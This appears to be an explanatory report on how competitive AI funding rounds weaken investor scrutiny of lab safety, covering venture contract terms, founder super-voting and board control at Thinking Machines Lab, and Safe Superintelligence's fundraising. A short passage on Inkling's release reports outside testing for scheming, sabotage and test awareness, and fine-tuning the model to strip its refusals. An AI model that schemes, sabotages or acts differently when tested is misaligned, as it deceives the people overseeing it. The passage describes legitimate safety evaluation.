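# Competitive AI funding rounds, founder control and investor scrutiny of safety

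## How investors gain scrutiny in a funding round, and how competition reduces it

In a funding round, a private company sells new shares to investors for cash, and both sides sign contracts that set what the investors may see and decide afterwards. AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, raise much of their money this way. AI companies of all kinds raised 82.7% of the $515.8 billion in US venture deals in the first three quarters of 2026, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026).

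A funding round lets outside investors examine a lab and bargain for rights over it. Some of those rights could affect the lab's safety practice, meaning what it does to prevent harm from its models: testing, security, release decisions, limits on use and safety staffing. An investor has leverage if it can change a lab's decision, either through a legal right or because the lab needs something from the investor. In an oversubscribed round, investors offer more money than the lab will accept, so the lab can choose those who demand least.

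Labs seldom publish their investment contracts. The best public guide to ordinary terms is a set of model documents from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade association of US venture investors. On October 2, 2025, NVCA (2025) announced new versions of five of them: the certificate of incorporation, the stock purchase agreement, the investors' rights agreement, the voting agreement, and an agreement on sales of founders' shares. Most venture deals start from these forms, according to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2025), and investors typically prefer them. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* lists avoiding bias toward either side among the association's aims. The forms show what venture lawyers treat as normal, but they are full of blanks and bracketed options, so they are not evidence of what any particular lab signed.

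### The stages of a round

A round starts with a pitch, in which founders present their plan, name the amount they want to raise and decide how much to reveal. No investment contract exists yet, so an investor's access to information depends on how much the founders want that investor's money.

The next step is the term sheet, a short document that records the price and the main rights. The lead investor, usually the one investing the most, negotiates it. Most of its terms are not binding. The exceptions in NVCA's model term sheet include confidentiality and the "no-shop" clause, which bars the company from seeking other offers for a while, according to Strictly Business Law Blog's *Guide to Negotiating a Venture Capital Round* (2017). The guide advises founders to keep negotiating with several investors until they have agreed many of the tentative terms, because a startup that settles on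 one firm early has little leverage left. This timing is awkward for the investor, because the no-shop clause removes its rivals only once the term sheet has settled most of what it might have asked for.

Investors then carry out due diligence before closing. They and their lawyers typically check the company's accounts, its main contracts, who owns its shares and intellectual property, and any legal exposure. The company also makes representations and warranties, which are formal statements about its condition that can make it liable if they prove false. These statements are the main subject of negotiation in the stock purchase agreement, as NVCA (2024) explains in a note to its model text. The agreement also sets the price, the closing date and the conditions for closing.

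The length of a funding round varies widely. Rounds for sought-after AI startups close in days, according to the investor blog SaaStr. Across the wider market, fundraising still takes longer than it did historically and investors remain selective, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Venture Beacon Q1 2026* (2026). Harris, writing about an earlier boom, argued in *How the Myth of the Hot Round Hurts Founders* that even the fastest-looking raises involve months of careful preparation. But founders do most of that preparation. A company can spend months assembling its materials and still give an investor a weekend to read them, and the investor's time determines how much anyone outside the company can verify.

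After or alongside the checks, the company settles each investor's allocation, the amount of the round that it lets that investor buy. Existing investors often have the right to buy first. Under the model terms in NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement*, the company must first offer new shares to its larger holders, who have 20 days to buy in proportion to their stake, so an investor with 5% of the company could buy 5% of the new shares. The *Investors' Rights Agreement* notes in a footnote that, in practice, companies often allocate shares by negotiation and investors waive this right, though it still strengthens their bargaining position. An investor that hopes for a generous allocation in a later round therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the founders.

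At the closing, the parties sign the contracts, the investors pay and the company issues the shares. After that, an investor can no longer threaten to withhold its money unless the deal is paid in stages, or tranches. The October 2025 revision added optional terms for such deals, which make the second payment depend on a milestone. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) gives annual recurring revenue of $10 million and a drug approval as examples. An investor could propose a safety milestone, such as an outside security audit. It would have to define the test precisely, because the firm reports that staged deals produce more disputes, many of them over whether the company has met the milestone.

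### What investors can see and block after closing

Due diligence ends at closing. After that, an investor scrutinizes the company through a board seat, information rights (contractual rights to receive accounts, budgets and other company information), and protective provisions (a list of decisions the company may not take without the consent of a class of shareholders).

A director sees the board's papers, can question the executives and votes on whether to keep them. NVCA's *Voting Agreement* (2025) includes a sample board with one director chosen by a named investor, one chosen by the founders and other key holders, the chief executive, and an outsider agreed on by the other directors. The drafters stress that the possible variations are almost limitless. Even so, the sample shows that an ordinary early-stage investor gets a voice on the board but nothing close to control. But the venture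 investor Greg Sands told Fortune (2025) that investors gain seats as a company raises more rounds, until their directors may outnumber the rest.

Protective provisions work differently, because they allow investors to stop a decision that the board has already approved. Venture investors normally buy preferred stock, a class of shares with special rights, while founders and employees hold common stock. NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation*, in the edition before the October 2025 revision, requires the consent of a set percentage of the preferred stock before the company may do any of the following:

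- sell, merge or wind up the company
- change the charter in ways that harm the preferred stock
- issue new shares that rank equally with or above the existing preferred stock
- pay dividends or buy back shares, with some exceptions
- borrow above an agreed limit
- set up a subsidiary that it does not wholly own
- change the size of the board or the number of votes each director casts

Optional items cover employee share plans and issuing digital tokens. All the items on the list concern the value of the investors' shares and their priority when money is paid out. None covers releasing a model, removing a safeguard or closing a safety team.

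Investors could still use a financial veto for another purpose. A lab that raises money every few months needs the consent of its preferred shareholders each time it issues new preferred stock. These shareholders may generally follow their own interests when they give or refuse consent, whereas directors owe duties to the company and all its shareholders. But preferred shareholders consent as a group, so a fund with 3% of the preferred stock cannot block anything unless it finds allies or has negotiated its own veto. The list of actions that need consent also tends to be short in early rounds and longer in later ones, according to Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet*.

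Of the three channels, information rights reach the most investors, many more than sit on boards. The model Investors' Rights Agreement gives them mainly to each "Major Investor", meaning any investor that, together with its affiliates, holds at least a certain number of shares. The form leaves the number blank, but the drafters suggest setting it high enough to avoid burdening the company and low enough to include investors who really need the information.

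| What the company must deliver to a Major Investor | Deadline in the model terms |
|---|---|
| Annual balance sheet, income and cash-flow statements, statement of shareholders' equity (audit optional) | 180 days after the end of the fiscal year |
| Unaudited quarterly accounts | 45 days after the end of the quarter |
| Statement of all shares and options outstanding | 45 days after the end of the quarter |
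| Unaudited monthly accounts (optional) | 30 days after the end of the month |
| Annual budget that the board has approved | As soon as practicable |

A Major Investor may also visit the company, examine its books and discuss its affairs with its officers during business hours. An investor below the threshold gets much less access. It may request the statement of outstanding shares once a quarter, and the company has 15 days to supply it. Under the model terms, every investor gives up its statutory right under Delaware law to inspect company records.

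The company and the holders of a majority of the Major Investors' shares can together waive or change these rights, even for investors who voted against it. But nobody can change a clause that names a particular investor without that investor's consent. All the information rights end when the company goes public, and the company may suspend reporting in the weeks before it files for a share offering if securities rules require that.

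### Why ordinary reporting reveals little about safety practice

Financial accounts don't separately record most of what matters in safety practice. A lab that cuts the testing period for a new model from three months to two weeks may report the same costs and earlier revenue, which would look like good news on a quarterly income statement. A detailed budget might reveal spending on security or on staff who test models, but the model terms don't require that breakdown. Quarterly accounts may also come too late, since they can arrive 45 days after the quarter ends, and by then a lab may have trained, tested and released the model.

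An investor could try to use its right to visit and ask questions, but the exceptions to that right are broad. The company need not create any new information, so an investor cannot demand a risk assessment that the lab has not written. Nor must the company show anything that it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential, or anything whose disclosure would harm the privilege between the company and its lawyers. Almost any lab could in good faith refuse on these grounds to share test results for an unreleased model, descriptions of its safeguards or reports of attempted break-ins.

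Some investors negotiate for an observer, a representative who attends board meetings without a vote and receives the directors' papers. An investor can learn more about safety decisions this way than from financial accounts. But the company may exclude the observer or withhold papers if the investor has a conflict of interest, or if access would be likely to reveal trade secrets or highly confidential information, cause competitive harm or endanger legal privilege.

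Strategic investors and foreign investors, both common in AI rounds, face extra limits. A strategic investor, which is also a supplier, customer or competitor of the lab, may count as a "Competitor". If it does, optional wording in the model denies it the regular accounts, and the board can refuse its inspections. Venture funds mostly avoid this label because a fund may own up to 20% of a rival lab without becoming a Competitor, as long as it has no right to choose directors there. Many foreign investors, including state-owned funds, want to avoid a review by CFIUS, the US government committee that examines foreign investments for security risks. Any one of the rights to a board seat, an observer or non-public technical information can trigger a review, so the model includes optional clauses that deny foreign investors any technical information, though they can still receive accounts.

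An investor that learned something alarming could say little about it publicly. The model terms require it to keep confidential information to itself and use that information only to monitor or make decisions about its investment. It may disclose what the law requires, but the listed exceptions do not cover voluntary warnings.

The standard documents do contain some clauses about AI and security, which reflect what venture lawyers have worried about so far. The model stock purchase agreement has a representation on generative AI in its intellectual property section. It covers a company's use of AI tools, not the behaviour of models the company builds, and the law firm Day Pitney (2024) links it to investors' worries about leaked trade secrets, ownership and coming legislation. The 2025 additions include statements about ties to China and other "countries of concern" and about access to sensitive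 data. Foley & Lardner therefore advises companies to map their computing resources and AI training workflows, particularly where foreign cloud or chip providers are involved. An investor could use such a map to find out where a lab trains its models, but not whether anyone tests them.

The closest thing to a safety clause is an optional cybersecurity promise. The company must make commercially reasonable efforts within 180 days to identify its trade secrets and personal data, restrict access to them, assess the threats and train its staff. A lab's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are surely trade secrets, so this clause would address part of the risk of theft. A separate list of policies for the board to adopt includes a code of conduct and rules on cash management, harassment, executive hiring, bribery and cybersecurity, but nothing on testing models or deciding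 when to release them.

The drafters wrote general forms for software, biotech and hardware startups, and they tell users to adapt the forms to the company, so the omission of AI safety doesn't mean they considered it and rejected it. An investor in an AI lab can ask for a safety report, a notice of serious incidents or a veto over changes to a safety policy. But because the standard form doesn't cover safety, the investor has to raise the subject itself and use bargaining power on it.

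### Super-voting shares

Founders normally lose their voting majority as they sell shares. Super-voting shares, which carry more than one vote each, postpone that. Suppose the founders hold a fraction *s* of all shares with *k* votes each, and every other share has one vote. The founders then cast *sk* votes for every 1 − *s* votes that the others cast, which gives them this fraction of the total:

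*sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*)

Founders hold a fraction *s* of the company's shares, with *k* votes per share, and all other shares carry one vote. The founders have a majority when *sk* is greater than 1 − *s*, which means *s* must exceed 1/(1 + *k*). With ordinary shares, *k* is 1 and the founders need more than half of the company. With 10 votes a share, they need more than 1/11, or about 9.1%, and founders who hold 20% of the shares cast about 71% of the votes.

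Suppose founders start with 40% of a company, and in every round the company sells new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company. If every share has one vote, the founders never have a majority. If their shares have 10 votes each and all others have one, they keep a majority through six rounds, when their stake has fallen to about 10.5%, and lose it in the seventh, when their stake reaches 8.4%.

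The formula applies only when all shareholders vote together. Investors who hold preferred stock with the ordinary rights can still vote as a separate class to choose their own director and refuse consent to a merger, even if the founders have 90% of the combined vote. Founders who want control over those decisions too must bargain for further terms.

### The founder terms in the most competitive AI deals

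Caine Moss and David Sikes, partners at the US law firm Goodwin, described those further terms in *When Everyone Wants In* in May 2026. They write that few of the terms are new, but that founders now ask for them more often, in earlier rounds and as a bundle, whereas they once used their leverage to seek just one or two.

Four parts of the bundle concern control. First, founders get a majority of board seats, the right to choose the majority, or extra votes for the seats they hold. Second, they get super-voting shares, typically with 10 votes each. Third, as holders of common stock, they get vetoes over acquisitions, future fundraising, major changes of direction, and the hiring and firing of executives. Fourth, they limit the investors' vetoes. For example, investors might be able to veto a sale of the company only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their money.

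Under the model Voting Agreement, a chief executive who leaves the job also loses its board seat, and only founders who still work at the company help choose the founders' director. The board protections in the Goodwin memo, however, do not depend on the founder still working at the company, so a founder could stop running a lab and still direct its board. Founders also have more freedom to use their vetoes if they hold them as shareholders rather than as directors, because a shareholder's vote raises fewer questions of fiduciary duty.

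The bundle also gives founders set windows in which to sell some of their own shares, and a class of founder stock that makes these sales easier and taxed less. Some first financings combine two rounds in a single closing, with a higher price for the second already agreed. This also reduces scrutiny, because investors give up the chance to check the company and renegotiate before a separate second round.

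Moss and Sikes see the shift only in a "narrow slice of the market", where investors compete intensely or the founders have an exceptional record or revenue path. Elsewhere, published data show that standard terms remain the norm, including protections that favour investors. The two lawyers don't say how many deals they are describing, and because their firm negotiates such deals, it may see unusual terms more often than most. Still, their account fits other reporting. Palazzolo wrote in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, published by The Information, that venture investors described going to unusual lengths to win over founders who had been executives at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Her example was Mira Murati of Thinking Machines Lab, who gained the power to overrule her own board. The largest AI labs plausibly belong to the narrow slice, and each raises far more than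 an ordinary startup, so terms found in few deals could govern a large share of the money. Such terms also tend to last. Moss and Sikes point out that the founders of Google, Facebook and Snap still have the control they secured early on.

### What it costs an investor to ask

A simple calculation shows one reason experienced investors might give up rights that they routinely obtain elsewhere. The figures are hypothetical.

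Suppose an investor expects to gain *G* from getting into a round. A certain right, say regular reports on safety testing, is worth *v* to it on top of that. If it asks for the right, the company excludes it with probability *p* and otherwise grants the request. An investor that stays quiet expects *G*. One that asks expects (1 − *p*)(*G* + *v*). Asking pays only if

*v* > *pG* / (1 − *p*)

If an investor expects to gain $100 million from an investment, and asking for a right carries a 5% risk of exclusion, the right must be worth more than about $5.3 million to justify asking for it. At a 20% risk it must be worth more than $25 million, and at 50% more than the full $100 million.

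Competition raises *p*, because a company with more willing investors than it needs loses nothing by dropping a demanding one. It need not reduce *G* much. In an oversubscribed round, the company has set its price below the level at which demand would match the shares on offer, so the investors who get in expect a good bargain and have more to lose. If the company raised its price to that level, the expected gain would shrink and investors would risk less by making demands.

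The calculation assumes that a company either excludes the investor or agrees to its request, which favors asking. A founder can also refuse the request and still take the money. Suppose the company excludes the investor 5% of the time, grants the right 25% of the time and otherwise admits the investor without the right. The expected cost of asking is still 5% of $100 million, or $5 million, but the investor gains *v* only 25% of the time, so the right has to be worth more than $20 million to justify asking.

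A lead investor whose money the company cannot easily replace takes less risk in demanding oversight rights, as does a strategic investor that supplies scarce computing power. If all the investors in a round insisted on the same right, the company could not punish any one of them by turning to another. But they have little reason to organise this, since each would benefit from a right that someone else took the risk of demanding. Economists have studied earlier startup booms for evidence of how far competition weakens investors' scrutiny.

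The value *v* also excludes harm to people outside the deal. It counts only what the right is worth to the investor through a lower chance of a lawsuit, a lost customer or a collapse in the share price. Suppose safety reports would prevent $500 million of expected harm to the public and $3 million of expected losses to the investor. To an investor that cares only about its return, the right is worth $3 million. That is below the $5.3 million threshold even at a 5% risk of exclusion, so the investor will not ask for the right.

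## Thinking Machines Lab: a founder who can outvote the whole board

Mira Murati gained the power to overrule her board in the first funding round of Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company she started soon after leaving her job as OpenAI's chief technology officer in autumn 2024. The company has announced the amount it raised and its valuation, but the control terms are known only from press reports. Those reports rely mainly on documents that potential investors saw before the round closed, so the signed contracts may differ.

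### The seed round, April to July 2025

In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Murati wanted $2 billion in a seed round, which is a startup's first substantial round of outside money. Garfinkle (2025) wrote in *Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion ‘seed’ funding* that the largest seed deal closed so far that year was $200 million, and that it was not yet clear what the company did. Investors could at least examine the team, which included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as chief scientist and two other well-known OpenAI researchers, Alec Radford and Bob McGrew, as advisers.

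The pitch reportedly contained nothing about products or financial plans. Some funds declined for that reason, according to Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*, which cites people familiar with the deal and doesn't name the funds. Their refusal does not seem to have delayed the round.

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. In June, before the deal was final, Business Insider reported that the company was asking each investor for at least $50 million, according to a copy of the article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The figure came from two unnamed sources. Most traditional seed funds cannot invest that much. Forty investments of that size would have filled the round, and each would have bought about 0.4% of the company at the final valuation.

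The $10 billion valuation in early reports and the $12 billion valuation in the July announcement reflect the same price. The company was valued at $10 billion before the investment, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), and the $2 billion of new cash brought that to $12 billion. The seed investors therefore bought about one sixth of the company in total.

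Murati announced the closing in July, before the company had released a product. The investors included Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, Accel and the trading firm Jane Street, according to McKay, in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round*. The research firm Sacra also lists the government of Albania. Murati promised a first product within a couple of months, with "a significant open source component", as PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Raises $2 Billion Amid AI Deal Boom* reported.

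### Five votes out of nine

According to documents shared with potential investors and seen by The Information, Murati has as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one. If there are four other directors, she has five of the nine votes. If investors gain another seat in a later round, she gains a vote too, so she keeps a majority whatever the size of the board.

Under the reported terms, Murati could outvote all the other directors at a board meeting, which super-voting shares alone don't let a founder do. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other shareholders and so replace directors who oppose him, but until he does, each of them has one vote and together they can defeat him at a board meeting.

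The Information reported that the decisions affected include accepting an offer to buy the company, firing executives and approving their pay. A weighted vote would ordinarily apply to anything else the board decides by majority, such as the budget or the choice of chief executive. The choice of chief executive matters most for safety practice because, although boards rarely decide themselves whether to release a model, a board that thinks a release reckless can normally threaten to dismiss the chief executive. Murati is the chief executive, so the other directors could dismiss her only if she abstained. Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, pointed out that she may be able to choose not to vote.

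Delaware, where most venture-backed startups incorporate, gives each director one vote by default. Under Section 141(d) of its General Corporation Law, a company's certificate of incorporation may give one or more directors more or fewer votes than the others. The same weights apply in board committees unless the certificate or the bylaws provide otherwise. Where the statute requires a majority of the directors, it then means a majority of their votes. The certificate itself must set out the unequal votes, so a private agreement with investors is not enough. Certificates are public filings, so anyone can check whether a Delaware company has adopted such a term, which is not true of most terms in a funding round.

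Extra votes do not reduce a director's duties. Under Delaware law, directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests before their own. A certificate can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Courts usually defer to directors' decisions made in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake. If Murati overruled four colleagues to release a model early, a shareholder who sued would have a weak case unless Murati had acted in bad faith or had a personal interest in the release. The case would be stronger if she approved her own pay or a sale that paid her more than other shareholders. These duties protect the public only to the extent that harm to the public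 also harms the company.

The other directors keep some influence too. In Delaware, a board can act without a meeting only if every director consents, so Murati would have to call a meeting to overrule them. They would get a chance to see the papers, object and have their objection recorded. A sale of the company also needs a shareholder vote. Under the model venture terms, it would need separate consent from the preferred shareholders, but neither Thinking Machines nor Andreessen Horowitz has published the protective provisions or information rights that investors in this round received.

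### Shares with 100 votes

Under the second control term, the founding team reportedly holds shares with 100 times the votes of ordinary ones. They would hold a majority of the votes as long as they owned more than 1/101 of the company, or about 0.99%. Founders who started with 40% and whose stake shrank by a fifth in each funding round would keep their majority through 16 rounds, compared with six if their shares had 10 votes each.

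The 1% figure applies to the founding team as a group, and only if its members vote together. A single founder has no advantage over colleagues whose shares also carry 100 votes. Nobody has published the company's list of shareholders, so the following figures are invented. Suppose Murati holds 10 of every 100 shares, the rest of the founding team holds 20, and everyone else holds 70. Then suppose some of the team leave and give up 15 of those 20 shares, which the company cancels.

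| Holder | Shares before | Share of votes before | Shares after | Share of votes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | 10 | 32.6% | 10 | 63.7% |
| Rest of founding team | 20 | 65.1% | 5 | 31.8% |
| Everyone else | 70 | 2.3% | 70 | 4.5% |

Before the departures, Murati needs allies among her colleagues to win a shareholder vote, but afterwards she can win alone. Departures could plausibly have this effect at Thinking Machines, because startup founders usually earn their shares over several years and lose the unearned part if they leave. But if people who leave keep their shares and the extra votes, some of the company's most powerful shareholders might now work for its competitors. It isn't clear from the reported terms which happened.

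Outside investors have almost no say in either case, apart from whatever separate consent rights they negotiated.

### The dispute over the board vote

Nnamdi Okike, co-founder of the venture firm 645 Ventures, told Garfinkle that the arrangement "invalidates the core function of the board", which is to provide a check on major corporate decisions. If one founder can win every vote, the other members effectively lose their say in questions such as when to sell the company. He expected the term to stay rare because investors wouldn't agree to it.

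That forecast has not held up well. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures had never seen such a vote in 25 years of investing, but he came across a second one within the same month, at a defence AI startup. Lawyers told The Information that this much control was unprecedented but might be becoming more common. A year later the Goodwin memo listed extra votes for founders' board seats among the terms that sought-after founders request. These accounts don't show how many companies have adopted such votes, and Okike may still be right about startups outside the most competitive deals.

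His objection to the term itself is harder to answer, and the term's defenders mostly argue that investors can live without the check. Sands called the vote a governance innovation because it stops investors from gradually taking over a board, and he attributed it to Murati's record and the high stakes in AI. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings argued that such terms sometimes only formalize the control a founder already has. He has a point about a company whose main asset is the people who followed Murati out of OpenAI, since directors who fired her might lose the team too. But a board that rarely uses its power to dismiss a chief executive can still influence one who knows it has that power.

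Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures gave the most detailed financial argument. In his view, an investor could assume a company such as Microsoft would pay one or two billion dollars to acquire the team, about what the startup had raised. Investors with a liquidation preference, the right to be repaid before other shareholders when a company is sold, would then recover their money. They would be taking a limited risk for a chance to own part of the next Google.

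Butler's reasoning would explain why experienced funds could accept so little information about products, since they were relying on the resale value of the team. But under the reported terms Murati could refuse any offer, so investors could not force the sale that was meant to protect them. A rival could also hire the researchers one at a time without paying the shareholders anything. According to The Next Web (2026), Meta began recruiting the founding team individually after Murati's company rejected its offer of roughly $1 billion. A sale at that price would have returned at most half of the $2 billion, so investors may have been glad of the refusal, but the recruiting that followed weakened the team they had paid for.

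Murati argued in a public appearance in June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). Her reported power to outvote the board would remove one such check at her own company.

### Departures and further fundraising

In summer 2025, Meta offered several Thinking Machines researchers large pay packages, and all of them declined, according to Palazzolo in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati*. But co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that autumn. In January 2026, Thinking Machines lost five people in a week, including Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, whom it fired. Four of the five went to OpenAI, and three of the six co-founders were now gone, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*.

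Accounts differ on how many people the company lost. The Next Web wrote in April 2026 that it had lost most of the team it was built around. The American Bazaar, citing Business Insider, counted about 13 departures from the founding team, or roughly a third. The second figure fits the company's size better. It had more than 150 staff by then, over four times as many as at its launch, which implies a founding team of around 35.

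The departures came while Murati was seeking more money. In November 2025, Bloomberg's sources described early talks at a valuation of about $50 billion, and some suggested as much as $60 billion (Reuters, 2025). The company wanted up to $5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. After the January departures, The Decoder cited a report that investors had grown uneasy. There is no known report that a round closed at that price.

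In March 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made a further investment of undisclosed size in Thinking Machines. The companies also announced a multiyear deal in which Thinking Machines will install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027, Forkast reported.

By September the lab was discussing a round of $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment. Accel would lead and Nvidia would supply about half of the money, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). The details came from a briefing Andreessen Horowitz gave its own investors. On November 9, *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (Realiteti, 2026), an article on an Albanian news site, described the company as close to securing $5 billion. As of early December, the round is not known to have closed.

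These talks test the idea, set out in Garfinkle's article on the board vote, that founders must keep earning such control because investors in later rounds will demand ordinary governance if the company performs poorly. Thinking Machines lost half its co-founders and still attracted offers at more than three times its 2025 valuation. It is not public whether the new investors have asked Murati to give up her extra board votes. They could not remove those votes without her agreement, because changing a Delaware company's certificate of incorporation normally requires a board resolution, and she would control that vote. They would have to make the change a condition of investing.

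### The first models and the safety work

Thinking Machines released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular use. On July 15, 2026, the company released its first open model, Inkling, publishing the weights under a licence that lets anyone download, alter and sell the model. It also released a smaller version, Inkling-Small, and launched a successor to Inkling-Small on November 5.

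Safety decisions matter more when a company releases a model's weights openly, because it cannot take them back. Users can also train a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests. Thinking Machines acknowledges both problems in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes three kinds of tests the company ran before releasing Inkling.

Thinking Machines Lab's staff first tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could apply that knowledge. The staff also tested how the models responded to harmful requests in text, images and audio. The company then gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and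 awareness of being tested. Finally, the company trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the dangerous-capability tests. This last test is the most informative for an open model because it approximates what a determined user could do after removing the safeguards.

The company found that even these altered versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than open models that anyone could already download, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the model sometimes complies with harmful requests that are indirect or framed as role-play, and advises developers to add their own filters.

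This is a substantial programme for a company's first model, but outsiders cannot judge it fully. The model card gives scores on two benchmarks of how models respond to harmful requests, but none for the dangerous-capability tests. The company also measures risk relative to existing open models. A lab that asks only whether its model adds to that risk can approve a more dangerous one each time a competitor releases a more dangerous open model. Thinking Machines itself says that finding no added risk is important but not sufficient, and that its approach must change as its models near the frontier. It has promised a fuller framework with access criteria and "stop conditions", meaning evidence that would halt a release, but the July assessment did not commit the company to any such conditions.

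### Whether investors influenced any of this

There is no known report that an investor requested these tests, delayed a model, pressed for an open release or had a say in Zoph's dismissal. Private conversations between founders and their backers seldom become public, so some influence may have gone unreported. The best-documented investor reaction is the reported unease in January 2026 over the loss of staff. The valuation under discussion later fell from about $50 billion to about $40 billion. The departures may have contributed to the drop, though no source establishes the cause.

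Nvidia has the clearest means of influence, which would come from the lab's need for its money and chips. If it put $2.5 billion into a $5 billion round at a $40 billion pre-money valuation, it would buy about 5.6% of the company. If those were ordinary shares with one vote each, and the founders held 30% of the stock with 100 votes a share, that stake would carry less than 0.2% of the shareholder vote. Forkast argues that Nvidia increasingly decides which labs survive and on what terms, but no published deal term gives it a say over Thinking Machines' models or safety practice.

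Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because people who download them need hardware to run them. Inkling's model card lists only Nvidia chips in its recommended configurations, such as eight B300 processors for the full version. But Murati promised an open-source component in July 2025, eight months before Nvidia's second investment. Nvidia was already a shareholder when she made that promise, so the dates don't rule out its influence, but nothing public suggests that the plan came from anyone outside Thinking Machines.

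## Safe Superintelligence: billions invested in undisclosed research

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised about $3 billion in its first year without releasing a product or publishing any research. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, also formerly of OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. The founders told investors to expect only one product, an AI that is safe and more intelligent than people, and gave no public date for it. Murati, by comparison, promised a product within a couple of months when she closed her first round at Thinking Machines.

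### What SSI offered investors

Launch dates and competition can tempt a lab with customers to shorten its safety tests. SSI's founders proposed to avoid both pressures. They announced "one goal and one product" and wrote that their business model kept safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion*.

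The plan protects SSI from pressure from customers but makes it more dependent on investors. Because SSI sells nothing, it has to pay for staff and computers with the money it raises. Axios pointed out in September 2024 that $1 billion might not last long and that SSI could often need more. A profitable company can easily manage if an investor skips its next round, but a lab with no revenue can run out of money if enough investors do so. The founders also said their business model provided this protection, but they are free to change that model. They announced no legal limit on what investors could demand.

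SSI also promised on its website to advance capabilities as fast as possible while ensuring safety "always remains ahead" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup*). The company has not published a measure of either, so it isn't clear how an investor would know if safety fell behind.

### The rounds of 2024 and 2025

The first round, in September 2024, brought in more than $1 billion from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global, SV Angel and NFDG, an investment partnership that SSI co-founder Daniel Gross ran with Nat Friedman. SSI had about ten employees at the time and a reported valuation of $5 billion. The investors together bought about 20% of the company if that valuation included the new money, or about 17% if it didn't.

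The investors paid entirely in cash. Cloud companies often pay partly in credits for their own computing services, which ties a lab to one supplier. With cash, SSI could choose its supplier, and by April 2025 it was doing most of its research on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's AI chips.

In February 2025, according to Nolan, Bloomberg's source said SSI was raising a second round of more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion. The venture firm Greenoaks was leading the round and planned to invest $500 million. SSI eventually raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Its valuation had risen more than sixfold in about seven months, while the company still had no revenue.

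At that price, $500 million buys about 1.6% of a company, and the whole $2 billion buys about 6%. With such a small stake, a lead investor would have no real say without a board seat or a contractual right. The price suggests strong demand, but no source gives the total that investors offered, so it is uncertain whether either round was oversubscribed in the strict sense.

Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had also become shareholders by April, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Reuters relied on one unnamed source and could not establish the terms. That same week, Google's cloud business announced a deal to sell SSI access to its TPU chips. Alphabet was now SSI's investor and main chip supplier, and it also competed with SSI by building its own AI models.

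### Nvidia's money and the disputed total

On July 27, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a "substantial" further investment in SSI and a long-term partnership with the company, without giving an amount. Bloomberg reported $5 billion, according to Verdict, but SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites Bloomberg only for "multiple billions of dollars". A month later, the Israeli business newspaper Globes also reported about $5 billion in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), but it named no source and may have been repeating Bloomberg.

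Press reports of the total SSI has raised are inconsistent. On the day of the Nvidia announcement, SiliconANGLE reported that SSI had raised more than $7 billion, citing the data company PitchBook. Globes also gave $7 billion. Neither made clear whether this included Nvidia's new investment.

| How to read the total | Raised before July 2026 | Raised including Nvidia's reported $5 billion | Difficulty |
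|---|---|---|---|
| The $7 billion includes Nvidia's new investment | About $2 billion | About $7 billion | The first two rounds alone came to about $3 billion |
| The $7 billion excludes it | About $7 billion | About $12 billion | About $4 billion would have come from sales of shares that nobody has described |
| Add up the reported rounds | About $3 billion | About $8 billion | The spring 2025 stakes of Alphabet and Nvidia may not be part of the $2 billion |

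The best-supported total is about $8 billion, the sum of the reported rounds. PitchBook's figure of "more than $7 billion" is compatible with that, but it appeared beside the $32 billion valuation from 2025, so PitchBook's entry might predate the new deal. In that case the true total would be nearer $12 billion.

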